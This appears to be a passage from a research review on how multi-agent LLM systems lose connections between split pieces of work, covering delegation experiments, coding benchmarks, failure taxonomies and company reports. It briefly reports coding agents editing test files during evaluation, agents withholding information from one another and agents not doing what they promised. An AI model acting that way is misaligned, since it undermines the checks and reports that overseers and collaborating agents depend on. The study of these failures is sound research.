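| Under required delegation | Cases | Flagged with required delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
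|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent read both figures | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different subagents read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| One subagent reported both to the lead agent | 72 | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| The lead agent got them from different subagents | 35 | 17.1% | 28.6% |

Delegation helped when both figures went to the same subagent and hurt when they went to different ones. The cases where the figures were split were only slightly harder for a single agent, so difficulty explains little of the difference.

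The gap between 72.2% and 17.1% partly reflects whether a subagent had already found the conflict, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to connect two reports than to read one. A subagent that sees both figures and notices the conflict will probably report it, and the lead agent then only has to pass it on. When the figures arrive in separate reports, the lead agent has to find the conflict itself.

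The 17.1% is also six cases out of 35, and single agents flagged ten of the same 35. A difference of four cases is too small to show that a lead agent with two reports is worse at noticing conflicts than an agent that has read all the documents. Still, these lead agents had both figures and missed the conflict 29 times, which makes this the clearest measurement so far of unrecognised interactions in a research pipeline.

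### Why optional delegation did best

All three models had their highest detection rate when delegation was optional. Optional delegation allowed overlapping assignments, which make it more likely that one subagent sees both figures, and it let the lead agent check the sources. Haiku used subagents in all 22 runs. It read both figures much more often than when it worked alone, and both figures reached the lead agent in 37.7% of cases, compared with 30.8% under required delegation.

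The GPT models' gains are harder to explain. They started subagents in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's subagents reported both figures in only one of 146 cases. GPT-5.6 flagged more conflicts than as a single agent, even though it read slightly fewer of the pairs. Perhaps handing off other work left the lead agent more room to compare figures, but with only two runs per task, this could also be chance.

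Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should avoid rigid, non-overlapping divisions when a task involves comparing documents. But the required-delegation condition made delegation compulsory, kept the subagents' documents separate and barred the lead agent from reading them, so the experiment doesn't show which of these three changes caused the loss. A useful follow-up would require delegation but let the lead agent open the sources, which might keep the extra reading and avoid much of the loss.

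The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of leaving an interaction unassigned, because no arrangement gave an agent the specific job of comparing figures across the subagents' documents. Some losses that appear at the handoff may therefore have started with the brief, if it didn't ask the subagents to report the figures. HiddenBench and Anthropic's hidden-profile test have the same limitation, because they give every agent the whole decision to make.

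Planted numbers are also an especially simple kind of interaction, because anyone who puts the two revenue figures side by side can see that they differ. A real review might depend on a clause in one contract that takes effect only because of a payment term in another, and a complete list of both contracts' terms wouldn't make that obvious. But real conflicts sometimes leave other clues, such as totals that don't add up or an email about the discrepancy. The detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary work. They also don't measure how common conflicts are, since every task had at least five planted in it.

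### Summaries that lose the link

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as preserved if both figures are present, but a summary can keep both facts and still lose the connection between them. In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this loss in a search agent built on a small language model that alternates between two roles. As the planner, the model sees the question and a running summary, and chooses the next search. As the synthesiser, it reads the results and rewrites the summary. Only the summary carries over to the next round, so every round involves a handoff, even though the same model does both jobs.

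Wu and colleagues inspected a sample of the agent's wrong answers by hand. On questions that required a chain of facts, the summary sometimes described two people or things correctly but left out how they were related. For example, it might include a singer's birth date and a village's population, but not that the singer grew up in the village. The planner then gave a wrong answer, although the agent had found everything it needed. This is a dropped interaction, one of the three ways an interaction can be lost, and a check for the two facts alone would have missed it.

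In other cases, the agent accepted a wrong claim early and then interpreted later evidence as support for it, much as Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants held on to their first preference. Wu and colleagues don't report how common either failure was.

These losses may still be worth accepting. When Wu and colleagues tried the same method with Claude 4.5 Opus, it averaged 66.1% on four sets of questions, compared with 60.6% for an ordinary agent that kept its whole history in one context. They suggest that summaries should record relationships explicitly, which could help when a document states the relationship. It would help less with two conflicting revenue figures, because neither document mentions the conflict and the synthesiser would have to notice it before recording it.

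## Controlled experiments with coding agents working in parallel

Zhang and colleagues planted conflicting figures in legal documents and needed another language model to judge whether each report had flagged them. Experiments with code require less judgement, because researchers can run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged program.

### Isolating the failures that merging causes

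Xia and colleagues built STALE, the benchmark behind the price-cache example, around this comparison. Two changes start from the same version of a program, and neither author sees the other's work. The researchers run the tests for both tasks on each change alone, then on the two changes merged, and count a failure as interference only if it first appears after the merge.

A pair is eligible only if each agent's change passes its own task's tests, which keeps ordinary coding mistakes out of the count. Reusing the same two changes matters too, because an agent that does a task twice may write different code.

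STALE has three tiers. In the *synthetic* tier, the researchers added four small helper functions to Django, a Python framework for building websites. An agent wrote code that called the helpers, while a script renamed some of them, gave them a new required argument or changed the type of value they returned. For renames and new arguments, the number of failing tests always equalled the number of helpers the script had changed.

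For the *mined* tier, Xia and colleagues collected 685 changes that Django's developers had reviewed and merged, paired those that edited a common file, and kept the 417 pairs they could test from a shared starting point. A GPT-5-class model did both tasks in each pair, once in each of two agent frameworks.

The *constructed* tier applies the scripted changes to 12 real Django helpers. In one task, the script renames `phone2numeric`, which converts the letters in a phone number to digits. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 writes a function that strips out spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`. Both changes work alone, and the version-control software Git merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program crashes because the new function still calls `phone2numeric` by its old name.

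| Tier | Without a message | With a message about the other change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.50 newly failing tests per run | 0.04 newly failing tests per run |
| Mined | interference in 1 of 834 runs | not tested |
| Constructed | interference in 105 of 108 runs | 89 of 108 runs succeeded |

The 105 out of 108 result confirms that real code can break this way after a clean merge, but it doesn't measure the agent's skill. The task required the agent to call the function, and no programmer could know that someone else was renaming it at that moment, so failure was almost guaranteed.

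In the message condition, the agent received an accurate description of the other change, such as a helper's new name. This rescued 82% of the constructed runs. Among runs that merged without a textual conflict, it rescued 93%, which implies that 12 of the 19 remaining failures were textual conflicts. Some of these conflicts arose because the agent learned that a helper needed a new argument and edited the helper itself. Git reports such conflicts, so they are much less likely to go unnoticed than a wrong price.

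But Xia and colleagues generated these messages from a template, and each described a finished change. Agents working at the same time can often share only a plan or draft code, which may be incomplete or change later.

### Two grading errors

The mined tier at first appeared to contain far more interference, partly because agents sometimes edited the test files, which could stop the official tests from being applied consistently. The researchers fixed this by discarding those edits.

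The other error came from running different tests on the separate changes than on the merged program. Suppose change B, on its own, breaks a test that belongs to task A. The original procedure ran only B's tests on change B, so it missed the failure. It then ran both sets of tests on the merged program, where A's test failed, and counted the failure as interference. Once Xia and colleagues ran both sets every time, the failure showed up with B alone and was no longer counted as interference.

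Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared after these corrections. The same mistake is possible in any study of split work. If the check on the whole is stricter than the checks on the parts, ordinary defects in the parts will look like interactions.

### Why reviewed code may understate the problem

GPT-5.5 also produced no interference in 72 runs on the most closely related mined pairs. Interference may be rare, but there are good reasons to expect more of it in work that nobody has reviewed yet.

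The agents wrote new code, but their task descriptions came from finished changes that Django's developers had already made compatible. A later author could often see the earlier change, and reviewers could ask for corrections. In one pair, one change altered the arguments a function accepts, and the other added code that calls the function. They work together because the first change only added to what the function accepted.

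The filters probably also removed some of the most closely related pairs. In a typical batch, 36% of the candidates conflicted textually, and another 33% failed a check on the starting version, often because it already contained part of one of the solutions. For example, the later of two changes to HTTP headers started from a version that already had a helper from the earlier one. Excluding such pairs is right for a clean measurement, but their changes are also likely to interact.

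The tests are another limit, since developers usually write them for one change at a time. For example, STALE would miss the price-cache error without a test that looks up a price before and after a bulk update.

STALE's choice of mined pairs works in the opposite direction. The two changes in each pair edit a common file, so they may be more likely to interact than a random pair, although changes to different files can interact too. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found that only 7.38% of 577,045 pairs of concurrent changes by agents edited a common file.

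Textual conflicts are far more common than the interference in STALE's mined tier. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found them in 27.67% of more than 107,000 changes that agents proposed on GitHub. They take time to resolve, but Git reports them. Researchers would need records of parallel work from before anyone repaired it to learn how often agents' changes pass alone but fail together before review. Xia and colleagues call for such records.

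### Two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks than scripted renames and let the agents communicate. Eight co-authors with software engineering experience wrote features and tests for 12 open-source libraries. For each set of features, they also wrote a joint solution to prove that the features were compatible. This gave 652 tasks, each with two features that tend to need changes to the same code.

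Two agents each implement one feature in a separate copy of the program. They can message each other at any time, and the system puts each message into the recipient's next prompt. A task succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the whole-view baseline, one agent implements both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
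| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time when working together, compared with nearly half the time alone. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. As with HiddenBench's larger groups, some decline is inevitable. If each agent had the same independent chance of success, the 68.6% for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed drop is steeper, but it comes from a small set of tasks.

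CooperBench failures are a much broader category than STALE's interference, because they include textual conflicts and cases where an agent got its own feature wrong. Khatua and colleagues address the second problem in the revised version of October 2026, where they report that the best models still fail about half the time on tasks where each agent can solve its own feature alone.

Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. So dividing the work wasn't the main obstacle. In the hidden-profile experiments, by contrast, people did badly too. Developers may do better here because they regularly merge code with colleagues and know which details to ask about.

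### Agreeing on lines but not on behaviour

Letting the agents talk reduced textual conflicts but didn't improve the final success rate. With GPT-5 and a plain Git merge, 13.9% of tasks succeeded without messages and 20.4% with them. When Khatua and colleagues also used more forgiving ways of merging, including a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts, 27.9% succeeded in both conditions, because the messages had mostly prevented problems that software could fix afterwards.

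The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, and some of it helped them avoid conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent stated a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Agents also mentioned more file names and line numbers in runs without conflicts.

These details settle who edits what, but not what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to extend the same function in Jinja, a Python library for page templates. The function groups items by a property such as city. One agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line ranges, but never confirmed whether the case option should be on or off by default. The first agent set it to off, the second reported it as on, and the task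 failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to share information or answer each other's questions.

In the most common failure, the agent had the information but didn't use it, which closely resembles an unrecognised interaction. Failures to share information are more like dropped interactions. Broken promises are a separate problem, since two agents can agree on a good solution that one of them never writes. Promises were also hard to check because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. The revised version also lists trouble with version-control tools.

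### Newer models and a lead agent

The coordination gap has narrowed for at least one newer model. In results from May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reports that two GPT-5.5 agents working together succeeded on 51% of tasks, while a single agent succeeded on 56%. This gap of 5 percentage points compares with 20 for GPT-5. The newer agents could also exchange code through Git while they worked, which may explain part of the improvement.

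A team with a lead agent and a second agent did better than either, at 61% to 62%. The lead implements one feature, then merges the other agent's work into its own and reruns the tests. It typically kept working for more than two minutes after the other agent finished, about as long as the other agent had worked in total. The lead therefore sees both halves before the work is complete and has time to repair them. The researchers had no token counts for these runs, so they can't say whether a single agent with the same token budget would have done as well. In a smaller test, removing the agents' shared notes cut the lead-agent team's successes from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46.

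Many of the remaining failures without a lead were mechanical. In 32% of all pairs, the two agents handed in identical code, usually with only one of the two features, because each had copied the other's work. In 72% of the failures, no tests ran because the merged code didn't apply or couldn't load. Splitting the work causes these problems, but they are easy to notice.

CooperBench's tests have faults of their own. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, found that 183 of the 652 tasks had tests that were faulty or demanded something the instructions left open. One task asked for support for two file formats, JSON and CSV, but its tests also required a third, YAML. Du and colleagues rescored the GPT-5.5 runs without these tasks:

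| Arrangement | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no lead | 51% | 59% |
| One agent | 56% | 66% |
| Lead agent and second agent | 62% | 74% |

Du and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they audited the benchmark while testing their own system on it, and most of the tasks they excluded were ones their system had failed. But the three arrangements rank in the same order with or without those tasks, so the ranking is fairly safe to rely on.

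The gap is sometimes wider. On 47 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone but only 13 times as a pair. Teams can also help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives each agent a separate role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points by working in a team, while Claude Opus 4.7 only went from 35.6% to 37.8%.

### When nobody has read both requests

These tasks leave open how much depends on the agents and how much on what they know. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. In its scenario, two developers independently ask their own agents to change the same program. The benchmark has 155 tasks of two kinds.

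In *complementary* tasks, the two changes have to fit together. They don't fit if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In *contradictory* tasks, both requests need changes to the same code, and the obvious solutions clash, though some joint solution satisfies both. For example, one agent might make a sorting function ignore capitalization while the other makes it sort in descending order, each by replacing the same line.

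The results below are for Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Lead agent with both requests, one subagent for each | 58% | 77% |
| One agent after the other, on the same code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |
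| Two agents at once, with the best message system | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The large losses come when no agent has both requests. A lead agent that delegated all the programming did nearly as well as a single agent, with two fewer successes on the contradictory tasks and three fewer on the complementary ones. Systems in which one agent splits the work may therefore avoid most of the loss, at least when that agent begins with a full description of both parts. This may depend on a strong model, however, since across six combinations of open-weight models and agent software, delegation lowered the average success rate from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

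Giving agents tests for their own part doesn't solve the problem. On the contradictory tasks, two agents working in parallel, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent that could debug against both sets of tests.

Most of the contradictory failures would be visible to whoever merged the code. In 58% of them, both changes passed their own tests but no combination passed, and Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases. Complementary tasks are closer to the price cache, because 53% of their failures merged cleanly but didn't work. The agents had chosen different names, arguments or data formats.

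The agents discussed the code where their work met in 88% of the conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary ones. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. STALE's message, by contrast, arrived before the agent needed it and described a change that was already complete. These differences probably explain much of why messages worked well in STALE but poorly here.

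Agents reading messages late can't be the whole explanation, because CooperBench put messages into the recipient's prompt and agents still ignored them. When agents took turns on the same code, showing them the history of earlier edits even raised the share of turns that overwrote the other agent's work, from 15% to 30%. Judging from the logs, agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task.

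Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their figures are conditional rates, like those from STALE's constructed tier.

### Swarms that build a game

Agents in larger groups have more ways to interfere with one another, but it is harder to say what the group should have achieved. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tracked how many of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to the shared program) were merged. It also measured *code sharing*, which is low when agents mostly work on files they wrote themselves.

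| Models | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large swarms | agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

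Changes in separate files can interact without causing a textual conflict, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the parts worked together. The finished games don't show whether they did either, because the games were bad with every model, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people. No single agent built the same game for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting the work contributed to these problems.

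Agents running the same model can also collide because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop", a sensible name for any one of them to choose.

### A search for security flaws

Anthropic's other experiment with swarms looks much more favourable to cooperation. In it, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They all got the same prompt, chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran its usual method, in which independent agents each search an assigned section of code.

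With Mythos Preview, the pre-assigned agents found 21 flaws and the swarm found 266. Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the swarm missed nine that the pre-assigned agents had found with a simpler method.

The totals aren't comparable, because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the pre-assigned agents used 6.5 million. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64. It could also search anywhere, while the pre-assigned agents had instructions to stay within each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories, which leaves roughly 32 to compare with the pre-assigned agents' 21. That comparison still counts the tokens the swarm spent searching outside the core directories. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in cost per flaw within them.

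Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from searching places that nobody had assigned to the other agents. Dividing up a search in advance can leave such gaps, but a longer list of assignments might fill them without any cooperation. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which could have helped too. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to give independent agents the same budget and the same freedom to choose where to look.

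The agents in this search also depended very little on one another, since an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the others' work. Some security flaws involve several parts of a program that are each harmless alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 266 flaws were of this kind, so we can't tell whether the swarm was better at finding interactions or just looked in more places.

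## Failure logs and reports from systems in use

Most of these experiments used tasks that researchers had built or chosen because the parts interact, so the results show how often the problem occurs when there are interactions to miss. Estimating how common it is overall requires looking at work that wasn't selected for that reason. The closest available records are logs of agent teams on standard benchmarks, bug reports from people who use multi-agent software, and accounts from companies that build it.

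### How researchers labelled 1,642 runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected logs of 1,642 runs from seven open-source systems. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistant work, and the models all date from early 2025 or before. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester.

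Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, to find out what goes wrong. They started without a list of failure types and kept reading until they found no new types in new logs. Three annotators then labelled five logs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions of the failures between rounds. The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification.

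By the final rounds, the annotators' agreement had reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from a handful of logs and from people who had just settled the definitions together. Annotators new to the scheme would probably agree less.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its agreement score with the human annotators was 0.77, and 94% of its labels matched theirs. Most failure modes are absent from most runs, so a judge can match a high percentage of labels by rarely reporting a failure. The model caught 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported.

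### A third of the failures but half of the runs

People quote two very different figures for misalignment between agents. One is about 37%, from an early version of the paper, and the final version changed it to about 32%. The other is 53.3%, which *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* calculated from the released data and then used to estimate how often briefs go wrong.

The lower figures are shares of all failures, while 53.3% is the share of runs with at least one misalignment failure. Suppose two of four runs each contain one misalignment failure and two other failures, and the remaining two runs have no failures. Misalignment then makes up a third of the failures but appears in half of the runs. Cemri and colleagues call their percentages the prevalence of each failure mode, which could be misread as the share of runs, but the 14 percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares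 of the failures.

Even the 53.3% depends heavily on which systems are in the collection. Misalignment appeared in 60% of runs with Magentic-One, a general-purpose assistant, and in 82% with HyperAgent, which fixes software. More than a third of the runs are conversations in a framework called AG2, mostly about mathematics problems, and they lower the average.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model. It labeled each failed run with every failure mode present, and separately with the main one. Counting only the main failure modes helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it leaves out any lost interaction that contributed to a failure without being its main cause.

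### Which of these failures are lost interactions

Most misalignment failures have little to do with interactions between parts. The table shows all six modes in the category:

| Misalignment failure | Share of all failures | Lost interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's actions don't match its own reasoning | 13.2% | No, an ordinary error |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Usually an ordinary error |
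| An agent guesses instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% | Sometimes |
| The conversation restarts and loses progress | 2.2% | Usually an ordinary error |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% | Often, usually unrecognised |
| An agent withholds information that others need | 0.85% | Often, usually dropped |

Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning, the largest group, can occur just as easily when an agent works alone. Withholding information is the closest to a dropped interaction. In one run, a supervisor agent had the user's login details, and a phone agent had the required username format. The phone agent didn't pass on the format and the supervisor didn't request it, so the logins kept failing.

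The published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of runs that each type of failure affects. Verification failures make up 23.5% of all failures and appear in 55.2% of runs. Each of those runs has at least one, so runs must average at least 2.3 failures. Needless repetition of steps makes up 15.7% of failures and can appear only in the 58.1% of runs with a system-design failure, so the average is at most 3.7. Withheld information therefore appears in about 2% to 3% of runs, and ignored input in about 4% to 7%. Together, they affect between 4% and 10% of runs, assuming that the paper and the released data use the same labels.

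This is the closest MAST comes to a prevalence figure, and it is shaky. If the model gets 6% of its labels wrong on average, its count of a failure that occurs in 2% or 3% of runs can't be very precise. The definitions also cover more than lost interactions, since an agent can withhold a fact that matters on its own. On the other hand, by the same arithmetic, agents guessed instead of asking in 16% to 25% of runs, and some of those guesses must have been about facts that another agent held.

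Unassigned interactions are harder still to find, because MAST has no failure mode for a question that nobody thought to ask. Some of them probably count as missing or incomplete verification, which makes up 8.2% of failures. For example, ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess, and its reviewers had checked little more than whether the code compiled. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the program against the overall objective, ChatDev's success rate on a set of small programming tasks rose by 15.6%. This suggests that some failures went unnoticed because nobody was checking the whole program, though many of those failures could have been ordinary bugs.

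Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their categories with MAST and found that two of them have no equivalent there. Both concern a lead agent that fails to discover what its peers can offer. They note that the systems studied for MAST have a shared lead agent and workspace, so this problem was less likely to arise.

The collection also contains few, if any, clashes between agents working at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a search of 600 of the logs for one type of clash, in which an agent reads a shared value while another agent is changing it. The search found none, which puts the rate in such logs below 0.61% with 95% confidence. But the logs record conversations and tool calls, and the systems weren't built around shared data that agents change in parallel, so the result is no evidence that errors like the one with the price cache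 are rare in systems built that way.

### What users report as bugs

Benchmark runs differ from ordinary work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems people have when building and using these systems. The researchers collected all 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 popular GitHub projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multiple agents, and the researchers read these and kept 944.

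| Category | Share of the 944 issues |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% |
| Memory and state | 14.7% |
| Feature requests | 13.2% |
| Implementation | 10.6% |
| Tools | 9.2% |
| Integration | 6.7% |
| Communication between agents | 2.6% |
| Ten smaller categories | 21.0% |

More than half of the "integration" category consists of failed connections to outside services, although the name suggests parts that don't fit together. Lost interactions are more likely to be among the 62 issues about coordination and handoffs in the orchestration category. The memory category has another 42 about lost context and 36 about agents that see different versions of the same state. These 140 issues are about 15% of the total.

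Most of Rehman and colleagues' examples are faults in the software that connects the agents. One user reported that the second agent in a sequence often couldn't see what the previous agent had stored. Another found that when agents ran in parallel, the system failed to combine their updates properly, so some agents' contributions were missing from the final state. In such cases, an agent can correctly pass on its half of an interaction and the software can still lose it. An ordinary software fix would help, but better models or briefs wouldn't.

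Rehman and colleagues conclude that most of the orchestration problems come from weak coordination rather than from the limits of individual agents. Their source is biased toward that conclusion, because people use a framework's issue page to report faults in the framework. Someone whose lead agent overlooked a contradiction between two reports has no obvious bug to file, because the software delivered both reports correctly.

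The sample is also surprisingly small. In a trial, two of the researchers judged that 102 of 500 randomly chosen issues (20%) were about multi-agent problems, but the final 944 issues are only 4% of the full collection. Either the criteria became much stricter or the filtering missed most of the relevant issues. Nobody knows how many successful runs there were for each reported problem, so the study can show which problems users report most but not how often they occur.

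### Companies that build agents

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, published the best-known argument against splitting work, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In its hypothetical example, two subagents have to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one building the moving background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

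Yan argues that the bird and the background can still come out in clashing styles even if both subagents see the whole task and the earlier conversation, because neither sees the choices the other makes while working. The same problem applies to the price cache, since no brief written beforehand could have included a rule that the cache introduced.

Yan therefore recommended using one agent that works through the task in order, with a separate model to compress its history when the task gets too long. But compression can lose interactions too, as the summaries in Wu and colleagues' search agent did. Yan's evidence is an invented example and Cognition's general experience, and the article doesn't count failures under either design. Cognition also had a commercial reason to argue for its own approach to building agents.

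The next day, Anthropic published its account of Claude's research system, which was much more favourable to splitting. According to ZenML, a software company that collects case studies of AI in production, the system performed 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests. The tests aren't public, and part of the gain may come from the extra tokens that multi-agent systems use.

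Anthropic's later advice favours using fewer agents, which is more believable because the company charges developers for tokens and so earns more when they run more agents. It reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a single agent with better prompts did equally well. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026) summarises similar advice from Anthropic's work with large customers, which is to build a strong single agent first, find out how it fails, and add more agents only to fix a problem that has appeared. Anthropic also warns that details are "often lost or summarized away" after several handoffs through a lead agent, but it gives no figures.

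The two companies disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's research subagents only read, while Yan mainly worried about agents that make changes in parallel. Ten months later, Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now work well, as long as only one agent writes and the others advise or review. Yan still thinks that loose swarms of negotiating agents are mostly a distraction.

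By then Cognition was also selling a version of Devin that splits a large task among other Devins and manages them. Yan's list of remaining problems is more persuasive because it describes faults in the company's own product. Lead agents wrongly assumed that their subagents could see what they saw, and gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well. Subagents that discovered something important for another subagent's work usually didn't message it. Yan thinks this is because the models had never trained in settings where they needed to.

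That last problem is a dropped interaction in a real product, described by people who had tried to fix it, so it is good evidence that the failure occurs outside laboratory tasks. But the article doesn't report how often it happened before or after Cognition's fixes.

Yan reports that Devin's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context, which agrees with Anthropic's advice on independent review. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which of the reported bugs to act on. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms or how many involved more than one part of the program.

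Both companies are comfortable with subagents that only read, which may be too optimistic. In Zhang and colleagues' legal tasks, the subagents only read documents, yet most of the conflicting figures they found never reached the lead agent together. When two agents each read half of a contradiction, they produce a tidy report that omits it, and a developer is much less likely to notice this than incompatible code, which may crash the program.

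*The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, argues that subagents should be disposable. Only the lead agent builds an understanding of the project, and the subagents' failed attempts and repeated file reads never reach it. But a failed attempt can be the only sign of a constraint that another part of the project also has to satisfy.

### Why quiet losses rarely reach the records

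A lost interaction appears in a bug report only if someone notices that the result is wrong, works out that splitting the task caused it, and writes it up. Users notice a crash without checking the output. But an answer that misses a conflict between two documents looks complete, and a user who delegated the reading is unlikely to compare the documents.

This can badly distort how common each kind of failure appears to be. To use invented numbers, suppose crashes and missed conflicts are equally common, but users notice 90% of the crashes and 5% of the missed conflicts. If they report everything they notice, the issue page will list 18 crashes for every missed conflict.

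Benchmarks with known answers make it easier to notice that a run failed, but someone still has to find the cause. Cemri and colleagues caution that missing information can look much the same whether an agent withheld it, another agent ignored it, or the system lost it. Omissions are especially hard to spot in a log of 15,000 lines because nothing marks where the missing sentence should have been. The annotator has to know that the missing fact mattered, which often means keeping both halves of the interaction in mind.

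An audit in *MASIF* (2026) suggests how much labelling can miss. *MASIF* is a collection of 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from MAST, in which a language model marked what the researchers call implicit failures. Two people checked 45 of the runs. Both accepted 64 of the model's 73 labels, and no label was rejected by both. But they also found 21 failures the model had missed, and only five of these were found by both.

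The small overlap between the two annotators' findings suggests that they also missed some failures. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals appear in both of two separate catches, and a similar method can be used here. If the annotators were equally thorough, each found 13 of the extra failures. If their misses were also independent, the estimated total is 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34, and the model and both annotators would have missed about 13. The true number could easily be higher or lower, since the estimate rests on only five shared findings. Most implicit failures also may not be lost interactions.

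The small size of many recorded tasks probably also makes lost interactions look rarer than they are in large projects. Many of MAST's programming tasks are simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, and its mathematics problems fit easily into one context. A large codebase or a business deal with hundreds of documents has far more places for two parts to affect each other.

Studies of software history avoid some of these problems, because researchers can repeat old merges and rerun the tests without waiting for a user to complain. STALE's single case of interference in 834 runs came from tasks in such a history, although reviewers had already made those changes compatible. Written reports have no equivalent of a test suite, so to measure how often agents miss connections in them, someone would have to reread all the material behind a random sample of finished reports. That would be a lot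 of work, because people usually split up this kind of task when there is too much for one reader.

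## Accident investigations and defect records in engineering

Accident investigators come close to rereading all the material behind a piece of work, which hardly anyone does for an ordinary report. When a spacecraft disappears or an airliner crashes, a board interviews the teams, goes through their files and works out who knew what. Software engineers have also classified and counted the faults in their software for decades. Both kinds of record concern people, who divided technical work and lost facts between the parts long before AI agents existed.

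### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. JPL was also responsible for the whole project, including systems engineering, which means making sure the parts work together.

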